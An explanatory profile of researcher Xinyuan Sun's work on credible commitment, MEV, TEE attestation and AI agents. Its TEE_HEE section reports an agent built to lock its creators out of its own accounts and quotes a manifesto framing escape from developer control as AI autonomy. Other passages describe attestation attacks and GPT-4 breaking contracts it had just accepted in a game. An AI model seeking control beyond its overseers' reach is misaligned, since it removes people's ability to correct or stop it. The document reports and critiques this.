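# Xinyuan Sun on trusted hardware, credible commitment and autonomous AI agents

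## Xinyuan Sun's background and the ideas the work rests on

Xinyuan Sun is a researcher in game theory and mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested parties reach a desired result. Sun, who writes online as sxysun, is best known for work at Flashbots, an organisation that studies how people profit from the ordering of transactions on a blockchain. That work, most of it co-authored, is about commitment, meaning how an agent, human or artificial, can bind itself to a course of action so that others can safely rely on it.

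Two parties may fail to make a deal that would benefit both because neither can show that it will keep its side. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats this as a key reason why rational actors fail to reach cooperative outcomes, and lists remedies people use, such as escrow payments and legal contracts. AI agents that trade and negotiate will need remedies too, but Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that law and regulation move too slowly to supply them. Software has an advantage over a person because other parties can read a program before they deal with it, but it is hard to show them that the program they read is the one running.

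### Career

Sun comes from Nanjing and took a dual degree in philosophy and computer science. In an interview for CertiK's *Ask the Expert* series, published before a conference talk in July 2021, Sun traced the move between the two subjects to the logician Alfred Tarski, who defined truth for formal languages, which computer science also uses. Under Tarski's definition, the sentence "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white.

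After graduating, Sun became an engineer at CertiK, a firm that audits blockchain software. Its founders specialise in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Sun worked on the compiler for DeepSEA, a programming language for such proofs. The 2021 talk covered DeepSEA's use against two kinds of theft from financial programs on blockchains. One relies on flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction, and the other on distorting the price data that a program consults.

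By November 2023 Sun was publishing from Flashbots. The programme entry for *Conditional Recall*, Sun's 2024 talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon, describes Sun's job as research "mostly in game theory and mechanism design". Sun also belonged to the group around Teleport, a Flashbots project. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* lists Sun, as sxysun, among the six creators of TEE_HEE, an AI agent with sole control of its own accounts.

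Schlegel and Sun (2025) developed the talk into *Conditional Recall*, a paper on agents that can commit to forgetting. Flashbots' *The MEV Letter* listed it that November under Sun's online name. The public record does not show what position Sun holds in late 2026. Sun is not among the speakers at the two gatherings that Flashbots hosted in late July 2026, one of them about AI agents, but this is weak evidence about Sun's position.

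### Kim's box and the prisoner's dilemma

Sun introduced the central idea in *MEV and Credible Commitment Devices*, an undated set of Flashbots slides, through a character named Kim. Kim has a box that will faithfully carry out any instruction Kim gives it. This is common knowledge, meaning that Kim and Kim's "frienemy" Don both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The box is a commitment device, which is anything that binds an agent to a course of action in a way others can rely on. The common knowledge makes the commitment credible.

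Suppose that Kim and Don face a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below, Kim's first.

| | Don cooperates | Don defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Kim defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Don does, Kim gains 1 by defecting, and the same holds for Don. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2. A promise does not help, because if Kim promises to do whatever Don does and Don cooperates, Kim can still get 3 by breaking the promise, and Don can predict this.

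Now Kim instructs the box to wait for Don's move, then cooperate if Don cooperated and defect otherwise. Don gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Don cooperates and the box does too. Kim is better off, despite giving up the chance of getting 3.

Don's choice depends on how likely Don thinks the box is to obey. If Don puts that probability at *p*, and expects Kim to defect otherwise whatever Don does, then cooperating is worth 2*p* to Don and defecting is worth 1. Don therefore cooperates only if *p* is above one half. If a betrayed cooperator loses 8 instead of getting 0, the threshold rises to 0.9, so a device that is good enough for small trades may be useless for large ones.

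Giving both players a box can make the instructions circular. If each box is told to match the other player's action, both cooperating and both defecting fit the instructions. If one box is told to match and the other to do the opposite, no outcome fits. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this circularity by having each box respond to the other player's box, not to the action that box chooses.

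Their illustration is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. With the payoffs above, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 2 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer faces aggression from the other side and gets 1. Acting aggressively without a lawyer also yields 1, and cooperating without one yields 0. Neither spouse can gain by changing course alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the two play the game only once.

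### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved that this works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, there is a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs the game can produce, including through lotteries over outcomes. The only condition is that neither player gets less than a hostile opponent could hold them to. The devices are voluntary, so either player may ignore them and play the original game. Game theorists call the result a folk theorem because it matches an older theorem of that name about games repeated indefinitely, with commitment taking the place of repetition.

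The proof constructs a mechanism in which each player submits a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back move. If the two proposals agree, the device adds the numbers, drops the whole-number part of the sum and uses the remainder to draw an outcome. For example, 0.7 from Kim and 0.6 from Don give 0.3. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot bias the draw. If the proposals differ, both fall-back moves take effect. Each player has chosen a fall-back that keeps the other's payoff low, so neither gains by proposing something different. The technique extends to more than two players, provided that those who punish a deviation can coordinate.

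The theorem covers too many outcomes. In the game above it covers 2 each, but it also covers mutual defection, and a lottery in which Don always cooperates while a coin decides whether Kim does, which gives Kim 2.5 on average and Don 1. Sun made the same point in the slides. A rational Kim would use the box to take 3 and leave Don with 1, rather than settle for 2 each. With the payoffs in the table, Kim could do that by having the box cooperate only if Don cooperates and also pays Kim 1; Don would then be indifferent between accepting and refusing. If both have boxes, either could end up with the 3, and Sun commented on this, "Not sure if desirable."

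Kalai and colleagues studied what is mathematically possible and left open whether such devices exist in real life and who would build them. Sun and colleagues used the theorem's definition of commitment and then turned to those questions.

### Maximal extractable value

Blockchains are an obvious candidate for the box. Anyone can put a program on one or read the programs there, and a network of computers runs them. But someone has to collect users' transactions and put them in order. Sun and colleagues call whoever does this the mediator. The mediator is the block producer on a blockchain and the auctioneer in an auction.

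The position is worth money. Suppose an automatic exchange holds 60 tokens and $10,000, and sets its prices so that the product of the two quantities is always 600,000, ignoring fees. If a trader sends in $3,000 to buy tokens and no other trade interferes, the exchange's cash would rise to $13,000 and its stock would fall to about 46.15 tokens, so the trader would receive about 13.85.

But the order waits in public view before it takes effect, and someone who sees it buys first. This front-runner pays $2,000 for 10 tokens, leaving 50 tokens and $12,000. The trader's $3,000 now buys only 10 tokens, which leaves 40 tokens and $15,000. The front-runner then sells the 10 tokens back for $3,000, making a $1,000 profit. The trader has paid $300 a token instead of about $217. Traders can protect themselves by stating the fewest tokens they will accept, but anyone who can see the order can also see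 that minimum, and can buy just enough first to leave the trader with only that many.

Front-running is buying just ahead of someone else's order, and back-running is trading just behind it. The profit from either is a form of maximal extractable value (MEV), which goes to whoever orders, inserts or leaves out transactions, or to those who pay for that power. Gazso and Salles similarly define MEV as value extracted by reordering, adding or censoring transactions.

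Sun and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the harm that mediators cause when they play the game themselves. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bids of $100 and $60 mean the winner owes $60. An auctioneer who can read the bids could add a fake one at $99 and collect $99.

Flashbots' own early remedy was to hide orders until they take effect. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes how the service Flashbots Protect sends a user's transaction straight to the firms that assemble blocks and keeps it out of the public queue. This hides the order from onlookers, but the user still has to trust whoever receives it.

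The same problem is worse for AI agents. Letting others inspect an agent's program makes its commitments believable, but it also lets a mediator simulate the program as often as it likes and pick the most profitable reply. A better system would keep the program's contents private while letting outsiders confirm which program is running.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Secure hardware offers roughly that combination. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. In TDX, Intel's version for cloud servers, the protected area is an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that other software cannot read. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), outside software can still write to that memory, but the hardware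 detects the change when the virtual machine next reads the altered location, and shuts the virtual machine down.

Suppose that Kim's box is a program in a TEE on Kim's own computer, and Don is far away and sees only messages on a network. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program inside, is supposed to let Don check what is running there. In the standard vocabulary of *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, the box is the attester, its signed statement is evidence, a verifier appraises the evidence, and Don is the relying party who acts on the result. Don can also act as the verifier.

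It starts with Intel's software measuring the virtual machine as the computer sets it up. The software computes a hash of the initial contents, 256 bytes at a time. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the input changes. This hash goes into a register that is locked before the virtual machine runs. Four more registers can record software that loads later, such as the operating system and applications. Each new entry is a hash of the old value joined to the new item, so a program can add to the record but cannot erase earlier entries.

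Don then sends the box a fresh random number. The virtual machine includes the number in a request to the processor for a report. The processor combines the number with the measurements and the version numbers of its own security software, then seals the report with a secret key that never leaves the processor, so only the same machine can check the seal. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the seal and signs the report. The signed report is called the quote, and outsiders can verify its signature. A chain of certificates links the signing key to Intel.

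When the quote arrives, Don checks that it contains the random number, which rules out a replay of an old quote. Don then follows the certificates back to Intel, checks that Intel has not revoked any of the keys and that the security software is up to date, and compares the measurements with the values the program should produce. If everything matches, Don can conclude that a genuine Intel processor started that program in a protected virtual machine. The program can also put the hash of a newly made encryption key into the report. Don then knows that, if the protection holds, a message encrypted with that key can be decrypted only inside the virtual machine.

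A fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what the program does. To find that out, somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the build has the same fingerprint, as Nous Research asked sceptical readers to do for TEE_HEE. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) likewise says that Intel vouches that the platform is genuine, while customers must judge the contents of the attestation report themselves.

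Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about that system. Don still has to decide whether to trust Intel, which made the chip and vouches for the certificates. He also has to consider that secrets can leak through side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses. Schlegel and Sun list several such attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Kim can also switch the computer off. A TEE may prevent the box from breaking its instructions, but it cannot make the box act, so it would be prudent for Don to settle in advance how to interpret a lack of response.

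Kim's physical control of the machine is the most awkward of these problems. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), several of them at Flashbots, point out in *Proof of Cloud* that a quote doesn't show where the processor is. Researchers have extracted Intel's attestation keys from machines they had physical access to, and attacks that tap the connection between processor and memory cost under $1,000. Anyone holding such a key could sign a convincing quote for a program that never ran in a TEE. Intel and AMD both say their products aren't meant to withstand these attacks, which is reasonable if a large cloud company owns the machine but not if Kim does.

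Rezabek and colleagues propose pairing Intel's quote with a second signed record, from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies, so that someone elsewhere can confirm that the program runs in a known data centre. They built a version on Google's cloud. Don would then rely on the cloud provider as well as Intel. The argument for trusting the provider is that, if caught tampering with its own machines, it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from the attack.

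## The limits of commitment devices for AI agents, 2022 to 2023

A blockchain used as Kim's box takes time to settle anything, and whoever runs it in the meantime can keep much of the gains the commitments were meant to bring everyone else. In an undated slide talk, *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, Sun combined both problems into one argument and applied it to AI.

### Blockchains as commitment devices

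The talk describes a blockchain as a "permissionless credible commitment device", permissionless because anyone may use it without asking. Such a device has four parts. The state is the record of all settled commitments. Commitment constructors are the tools for making new ones. The settlement function computes the new state from the list of commitments people have submitted. The blocktime is how long the device takes to collect the commitments, settle them and broadcast the result.

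In the prisoner's dilemma, the state records each player's move. The constructors let a player send either a plain move or a rule for replying to the other player's move. If Don sends "cooperate" and Kim sends "copy Don", the settlement function feeds Don's move into Kim's rule and records that both cooperated. If both send rules, neither rule has a move to reply to in this simple version. Kalai and colleagues found a way around this circularity.

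Ethereum's block time is about 12 seconds. Until that time has passed, the players do not have common knowledge of the result, and nothing binds the mediator processing their commitments.

### Who keeps the gain

Suppose a third person, C, owns the box. Sun modelled this as a cooperative game, which gives each possible coalition a value equal to the total its members can secure together.

| Coalition | Value |
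|---|---|
| Kim alone, or Don alone | 1 |
| C alone | 0 |
| Kim and Don | 2 |
| C and Kim, or C and Don | 3 |
| All three | 4 |

The values follow from the original dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1, a player with the box can take 3, and mutual cooperation gives the two players 4 in total.

A division of the 4 is stable if no coalition could do better by leaving. C and Kim can get 3 without Don, so they must receive at least 3 between them, which leaves at most 1 for Don. Don can get 1 alone, so he receives exactly 1. By the same reasoning Kim receives 1, and C gets the remaining 2. The box raises the total from 2 to 4, and C takes the whole increase. An equal split of 4/3 each is unstable, because C and Kim would have only 8/3 between them and could get 3 by leaving together.

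Sun also pictured this as an auction in which Kim and Don bid for the use of the box. The winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1, so each is willing to bid up to 2. A winner who pays 2 ends up with 1, so the players are no better off than they would be without the box.

All this depends on C having no competitor. If Don can hire a different box, the amount that C and Kim can secure depends on whether he does, and a single number for each coalition cannot express that. Sun discussed games with this kind of dependence in another talk, *Credible commitment devices, MEV, and coalition formation*, whose summary concludes that using such devices necessarily produces MEV. The three-player game supports a narrower claim, that a mediator without rivals could take everything the device adds.

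Flashbots also funded outside work on the question through grant FRP-26, for which Sun was the contact. 20squares' *Credible Commitments via Open Games* (2022) proposed software models in which two players send their commitments to a coordinator who decides the order. 20squares expected bribing the coordinator to be a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. A second model would move the game to an automatic exchange to study how the players' beliefs about each other affect MEV. The project is listed as completed, but the proposal contains only expected results.

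### Games faster than a block

Others besides the mediator can act before the device settles. Suppose the automatic exchange described earlier holds 60 tokens and $10,000, and one user wants to buy ten tokens while another wants to sell ten. At the starting price, they could trade with each other for about $1,667. But they cannot find each other and agree within the blocktime, so each goes to the exchange.

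The buyer pays $2,000. A bot then sells ten of its own tokens at the raised price, also for $2,000. The second user's sale now brings in only $1,429, and the bot buys its ten tokens back for the same amount. The bot makes $571, which is what the two users lost by not trading directly with each other.

Sun generalised from cases like this in a seven-step "proof sketch". "Aligned" here means that the players reach the outcome people want.

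1. Commitments align players through enforcement and common knowledge of enforcement.
2. Commitment devices have a speed limit.
3. If a game lasts longer than the device needs, people can largely align it and know how to.
4. Intelligence has no speed limit.
5. Intelligent agents will therefore play games that start and finish before the device can react.
6. Many of those games have bad outcomes, and their payoffs are correlated with those of slower games.
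7. So there will always be some misalignment, or MEV.

The slides list four remedies: slowing the agents down, speeding the commitments up, coordinating by some means that has no speed limit, and limiting the number of misaligned games. Sun concentrated on the last, mainly through privacy.

The claim that commitment devices have a speed limit seems right. *Protocols are Lightcones*, a later, also undated essay that restates the argument, notes that reaching common knowledge takes at least two trips at the speed of light, or about 67 milliseconds for computers 10,000 kilometres apart. Intelligence has physical limits too, as Sun acknowledges in the slides, but the argument only requires that some agents can act within the blocktime, and trading bots already do.

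The argument's weak point is the claim that many fast games turn out badly. Sun supports this claim with examples from trading, but it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Two delivery robots choosing which side of a corridor to pass on want the same thing, so neither gains by breaking an agreement. Agents that meet often can also punish a cheat in the next round without a commitment device, and fast agents get more rounds. The argument shows a gap in what commitments can cover, but how much harm the gap causes is an empirical question.

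*Protocols are Lightcones* proposes an upper limit on that harm. If conditions stay constant, the limit is the product of four quantities: the time between settlements, the number of items whose order is still open, the share of those items that an attacker can see, and the value of rearranging one. With two seconds between settlements, five open items, 80% visibility and $50 an item, the product is 400. Collecting the orders into a single batch reduces the open items to one and the product to 80.

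The essay describes its numbers as illustrative and its theorems as "design-level bounds". Its result is in dollars only if the $50 is a rate per second. An upper bound on losses also doesn't show that anyone will lose anything. The formula does show that a designer has options besides speed.

Sun's third step, that people largely know how to align slower games, is doubtful as well. *Why AI?*, an essay on Sun's HackMD account that seems to date from 2023, argues nearly the opposite. It recommends starting with fast games because their structure is relatively certain, whereas slow games are so uncertain that trying to structure them can do harm. The essay's example of a fast game is bots back-running each other, which the slides put beyond the reach of commitments, so it is hard to reconcile the two by taking "fast" to mean faster than a court but slower than a block.

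### MEV and AI alignment

Sun also claims in the slides that MEV games are "exactly same as the AI alignment/coordination game". Sun reasons that the bots that hunt for MEV approximate a powerful AI well, because they optimise hard and move faster than anything that could bind them, while ordinary users send slow and simple transactions. Phil Daian was more careful in *MEV for AI people* and put a question mark in the equation. Daian's ideas were also the basis of SUAVE, the system discussed below.

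Sun compared flash loans to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the puzzle, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it foresees that the player will take that box and leave a smaller, visible prize. The predictor acts first, but its action depends on the player's later choice. Similarly, a flash loan pays out first, but the payout stands only if the borrower then repays. The comparison is about commitment and does not cover what an AI wants.

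The equation leaves out how an AI comes by its goals. A trading bot's goal is known because its owner wrote it to make a profit. Much of the difficulty in AI alignment is that developers cannot be sure which goals a system has picked up in training. Making the system forfeit a deposit if it breaks a promise changes which actions best serve its goals, but doesn't reveal or correct those goals, and a system that cares little about the deposit will not be deterred. A slow system can also be misaligned. It could pursue a bad goal over months while remaining visible at every settlement.

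Early in the talk, Sun defines alignment as "choosing desired outcomes", which makes the two problems look alike. *Why AI?* more usefully distinguishes alignment that works on the agent from alignment that works on the game. MEV research has a lot to offer the second.

### Privacy and SUAVE

The front-runner in the earlier example spent $2,000 on tokens because it knew that a purchase was about to follow. If the order were hidden, buying first would be a gamble. The front-runner would get back only about $1,429 if the order turned out to be a sale of ten tokens. This is why Sun is interested in privacy, which leaves fast agents with fewer profitable side games.

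SUAVE (Single Unified Auction for Value Expression) was Flashbots' plan for putting this into practice. Flashbots announced it in November 2022 in *The Future of MEV is SUAVE*. In April 2023 Sun wrote a draft specification and labelled it a personal, unofficial interpretation. *Suavoma*, a set of outside notes on the draft, summarises Sun's view of SUAVE as a commitment device that privately settles "higher-order commitments" for other commitment devices, such as Ethereum.

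*SUAVE, its contracts and higher order commitments* explains that Sun's term means commitments that refer to other players' commitments, like those of the flexible lawyers in the divorce example.

Sun's note *Programmable Privacy* applies the idea to information. A trader's order could check what a trading bot has committed to do with it, and cancel itself if the commitment is unsatisfactory. Where a full check is too expensive, the trader could reveal only part of the order. In return for learning the size of the trade, a bot might promise that the price will slip by no more than 1%, and that it will pay the trader 1 ether if the price slips further.

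Sun thought it impractical to examine in advance every program that might use the information, and saw that checking at the moment of use delays settlement. Two commitments that depend on each other may also loop forever. Charging for computation would discourage people from sending such loops deliberately, and ready-made templates would spare most users from writing commitments themselves.

A harder objection to answer, raised in *Suavoma*, is that if SUAVE beats slower blockchains by settling faster, "someone can just make a 'SUAVE 2'" with fewer validators and less delay, and the race starts again. One partial answer is that not every game needs the fastest device. *SUAVE PEPC Reply to Xyn*, a discussion with Sun, considers a slower scheme built into Ethereum's own protocol for games where credibility matters more than speed, and leaves exchanges to SUAVE. But that doesn't help in games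 where speed decides the winner.

Flashbots has not launched SUAVE in the form Sun described. It ran test networks, and its *Announcing Our New SUAVE Testnet* introduced one called Toliman, whose nodes ran inside TEEs. Flashbots then shifted its effort to BuilderNet, a network in which several operators run the same block-building program in TEEs and share the orders they receive. The first operators were Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind, at a time when two parties built 90% of Ethereum's blocks. According to its *Migrating to BuilderNet*, Flashbots stopped running its own centralised block builders on 5 December 2024, apart from a few backups.

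About three years after proposing the SUAVE roadmap, Flashbots revised it in *decentralized building*. SUAVE now refers to the end of a phased plan, a worldwide block-building network that any single machine can join or leave. It is no longer "a monolithic top-down product". Flashbots placed itself at the start of the first phase beyond the status quo, in which the network would still produce the same block if any one operator failed.

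### Mediators in cooperative AI

AI agents may need a mediator even when they don't use a blockchain. In their November 2023 paper, Sun and colleagues argued that research on cooperative AI often assumes an honest mediator without saying so. Some learning methods, for example, let each agent see its opponents' internal parameters so it can anticipate how they will learn. Companies are unlikely to publish those parameters, so a mediator would have to vouch for them. The mediator could take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent could prove it. Agents could instead guess at each other's behaviour, but they would lose some of the gains from cooperation.

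The paper uses a game about two drivers at a crossing to show how much an equilibrium can depend on the mediator. The game is symmetric, so the table gives one driver's payoff for each pair of moves.

| | Other goes Fast | Other uses Caution | Other Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| **Caution** | 1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| **Stop** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Two times in three, a traffic signal shows one driver Fast and the other Stop. Otherwise it shows one Caution and the other Stop. Each driver is equally likely to get the better instruction, so a driver who obeys gets a payoff of 7 a third of the time, 6 a sixth of the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 4.33.

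If one driver ignores the signal and always goes Fast while the other obeys, the first driver's average payoff is 4.0. Always using Caution or always Stopping gives an even lower average. Obedience by both drivers is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by switching to one fixed move. Many learning algorithms converge to such equilibria because they compare an agent's results with what each fixed move would have produced.

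But a driver who can react to the signal can do better by disobeying it. A driver told to use Caution knows that the other will Stop, and so gets 7 instead of 6 by going Fast. If both drivers can see the whole signal, the one told to Stop can also gain by going Fast, getting 3 instead of 2 against Caution. If both go Fast, they crash and get 0. The equilibrium therefore holds only if something outside the game makes the drivers obey.

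Sun and colleagues suggest that a driver who disobeys could forfeit a deposit of more than 1. Letting the two cars inspect each other's programs is less reliable, because a car that misreads "Caution" as "Fast" gains an advantage. Deposits must be larger than what a cheat could gain, which is hard to know beforehand in real markets. The paper mentions a $20 million loss in 2023 from an attack on a commitment system whose penalties were too small relative to the possible gain.

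A deposit also doesn't protect against a dishonest signal. If one driver bribes the mediator to say "Fast" every time, that driver gets 7 a round instead of an average of 4.33, and could pay the mediator about 2 a round and still profit. The other driver obeys and gets 2. A single round wouldn't prove cheating, because an honest signal favours the bribing driver a third of the time. An honest mediator would favour that driver five times in a row only once in 243 tries, so one who always cheats would soon look suspicious, but one who cheats occasionally could go undetected for much longer.

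The charge is persuasive as a criticism of assumptions, but the paper has no experiments. It ends by calling for them and proposes blockchains as a testing ground where agents would deal with real money and real attackers. Sun also interviewed other researchers on the subject for a video series, beginning with Barnabé Monnot, a co-author of the paper. Flashbots' *What is the major value proposition of crypto?* introduced the series. In 2023 and 2024 Sun helped run gatherings for blockchain and AI researchers, including cryptoXai.wtf (a small workshop on commitment devices) and Agentic Markets at the machine-learning conference ICML.

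### Offering contracts to language models

Flashbots backed one early experiment, FRP-38. *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games* describes its simulations, in which Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could bind themselves with contracts. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a harvest game. In the public goods game, everyone does best if all pay into a shared pot, but each player does better by keeping the money. In the harvest game, players pick apples from a shared orchard that recovers poorly if they take too many. The researchers varied the mix of models and whether the commitment devices were full or partial.

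Contracts greatly increased cooperation in the simpler games, up to the best outcome for the group, but their effect varied in more complicated ones. The write-up gives no figures for either result. It doesn't mention Sun, so Sun's role in this project is unclear, unlike in FRP-26.

In the harvest game, GPT-4 several times proposed or accepted a contract against picking nearby apples, even when it stood among plenty of them, then picked them anyway and incurred the penalty. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 rejected contracts more often. Flashbots took GPT-4's behaviour as a sign that it was "pro-social", but GPT-4 may simply have failed to plan ahead, since it broke contracts it had just agreed to.

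All three models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The experiment tested whether language models would use an honest mediator. It did not include a mediator with its own interests, which was the danger that worried Sun and colleagues most.

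## An AI agent with its own accounts, 2024

Sun's next projects put the mediator inside a TEE, where users could check what it would do instead of trusting it. They began with accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Someone who lends a friend an account normally has to share the password, and the friend can then post anything as long as the password works.

### Teleport and the magic show

Account-Link's *Teleport*, an undated project page that seems to be from mid-2024, describes a system that lets the owner of an account create a link whose holder can post once from that account. The link is also a blockchain token, so the holder can sell it or give it away.

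The owner can attach a condition in plain English, for example that the post must be about cute cats, or that Germany must have beaten Spain at Euro 2024. When someone uses the link, the program uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the condition holds. The program runs in a TEE, which also holds the account's access token. Remote attestation lets the owner verify that the program will post only once and never skip the GPT-4o check.

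Account-Link called this a first step towards "cooperative AI with credible commitments over private digital resources". One suggested use was a bet in which the loser lets a friend write a mocking post on the loser's account. But the commitment was weak. GPT-4o ran outside the TEE, so attestation could show that the program requested a verdict and acted on it, but not that the verdict was right. The loser could also withdraw Teleport's access in X's settings before the friend posted, or delete the post afterwards. Account-Link described the project as "a provocative stunt" and warned that nobody had audited the code.

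The team then used Teleport at a magic show on YouTube. The magician was Bobu, a character from the Azuki digital-art collection whose token holders vote on how to use him. Sun, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *TEE-enabled Social Games* that the trick was to make many volunteers' accounts post together. Each account needed to post only once, but the volunteers had to give the show's app permission to post, follow and unfollow at will. An organiser who kept those permissions might be tempted to use them again, or a thief might steal them and advertise scams from the volunteers' accounts.

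In the show, only the TEE held the access tokens, and its program posted once from each account. The Arbitrum blockchain stored a public log of the show and the count of used permissions. If the count had been stored only in the TEE's files, an operator could have restarted the TEE from an old copy of them and made a used permission look unused.

Sun and colleagues acknowledged several weak points. The program got its blockchain data from an outside company, QuickNode, and false data could have disrupted the limit of one post. Whoever held the app's developer account at X could have stopped the performance by revoking the app's keys. The team had no security audit and kept changing the code until shortly beforehand, which they thought acceptable for a magic trick.

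They called this partial encumbrance, because the TEE controlled an access token while each volunteer kept the account. For higher stakes, they suggested full account encumbrance, which puts the account's own credentials in the TEE so that nobody can use them except as the TEE's program allows. TEE_HEE applied full encumbrance to an account meant to belong to an AI.

### The hidden person

By October 2024 the best-known AI account on X was Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey. It had received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its fans had launched a token, GOAT, that made it rich. On 20 October it misspelled "groups" in a post. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, followers took the typo to mean that a person was writing the posts, and some sold their GOAT.

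A typo is poor evidence of whether a person or a language model wrote a post, since a model can make typos and a person posing as one can avoid them. *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the creators' account of TEE_HEE, starts from this difficulty and calls it the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. The six creators, including Sun, came from Teleport and the AI company Nous Research. They pointed out that a person still had to post Truth Terminal's output or manage its credentials. Even if Ayrey relayed every word faithfully, followers could not confirm it.

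*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) nonetheless describes Truth Terminal as managing its X account and wallet independently, so even specialists disagree about how much it did itself.

The creators of TEE_HEE wanted an account whose password no person had ever seen, because nobody can check whether a developer who promises to forget a password has forgotten it.

### What each part of TEE_HEE proved

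The wallet was the easy part, because on Ethereum whoever has the private key controls the money. TEE_HEE's program generated the key inside the TEE and contained no instruction to send it anywhere.

The X account was harder because people had set it up and knew its password, so the program had to lock them out. It replaced the password with one it generated, and did the same for the linked email account, since anyone who could read the email could reset the X password. It also checked that the email account had no recovery option, removed any phone number and connected apps from the X account, and ended all open sessions.

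The program requested a signed quote as its attestation just after changing the password, and put the account's name in a field that the program itself fills in. A quote with that name shows that the program had taken over the account, provided that the code does what its authors say. They published the code so that others could check.

The check was laborious and had gaps. Phala, which made the software that ran TEE_HEE's virtual machine, explains the steps in *truth of AI Agent*. The hardware had recorded a hash of the configuration file, which named the program to load. But the file also contained passwords for outside services, so the team could not publish it. Instead it offered a zero-knowledge proof, which showed, without revealing the file, that it matched the recorded hash and named the right program.

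Outsiders could inspect the operating system but could not yet rebuild an identical copy from its source. Phala says three registers record the system's start-up, but two of them were blank, without explanation, in the quote it decoded, so evidence about that stage had to come from the other measurements. Phala also claimed that even a hacker with physical access could not tamper with the agent, which is more than Intel claims for the chip.

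### What stayed outside

TEE_HEE's memory, its accounts and the loop that decided when to post all ran inside the TEE, but its language model ran outside. The program sent each request to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, and Nous Research stated openly that the team was trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter, or at the company running the model, could have written TEE_HEE's posts by hand without affecting the attestation.

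TEE_HEE's control of the account was exclusive only in relation to its creators. X could suspend the account, and the email provider could presumably read a password-reset message. The creators could also switch off the one machine that TEE_HEE ran on.

TEE_HEE could have worked without controlling the account. The creators noted that an agent could sign each post with its private key, and readers could ignore unsigned posts. Signatures would identify the agent's posts, but a person with the password could still delete them or add others, and most readers would not check the signatures.

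### After the release

TEE_HEE started posting on the afternoon of 29 October 2024, California time. According to Phala's timeline, the creators announced it at 4.11 pm, a stranger launched a token, $TEE, at 4.45 pm, and the creators published the agent's code at 7.19 pm. The first buyers of $TEE therefore could not read the code before they bought.

Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reported that the token's total value approached $50 million within six hours and had fallen back to $20 million by the next day. TEE_HEE's profile and Nous Research both denied any connection with a token. Phala argued that the attestation made the lack of a connection easy to verify. The attestation could show that the program had not created the token, but not what people had done with their own money. Deep Tide TechFlow noted that the first address to send money to TEE_HEE's wallet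 had bought $TEE very early. Anyone could send money to the wallet, so this does not implicate the creators.

TEE_HEE was still running in mid-November, when Sun and six others built an AI "CEO" at a hackathon in Bangkok. The CEO had a public half and a private half. According to *TEE.CEO*, the public half ran "alongside tee_hee_he". The private half reversed TEE_HEE's design by running only the language model's computation inside a TEE. By mid-November, TEE_HEE's creators should have been able to recover its account, because the program was due to release the credentials after seven days. The public record does not show whether they used the credentials.

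### Two versions of the same text

Teleport and Nous Research each published a version of *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*. In its version, Teleport calls for "irrevocable delegation" and says that an AI that cannot run away is not alive. Nous Research's version omits the remark about running away and a list of three requirements for autonomy, although the sentence that would introduce the list still ends in a colon. It also adds that TEE_HEE has "secure guardrails" and makes other similar changes.

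| | Teleport | Nous Research |
|---|---|---|
| **What an AI under its developer's control lacks** | "full agency" | "larger agency" |
| **Interference by developers after launch** | "physically impossible" | "difficult" |
| **Title of the closing declaration** | "Manifesto" | "Thoughts" |

Both versions described the same system. After seven days the program would print the credentials to a log, so that a person could recover the account or pass it to another AI, which meant the delegation was never irrevocable. Yet even the milder version ends by saying that the credentials lie in "silicon fortresses where even their creators cannot tread". *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper on cryptographic identity for AI agents, more accurately describes a design in which no developer can act as the agent "during the run".

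The quote records what was true when the program took over the account, and its signature remains valid after the seven-day limit. A follower who checked only the signature in December could not have told who controlled the account by then. The follower would also have needed to know about the limit, which the creators had announced in their post.

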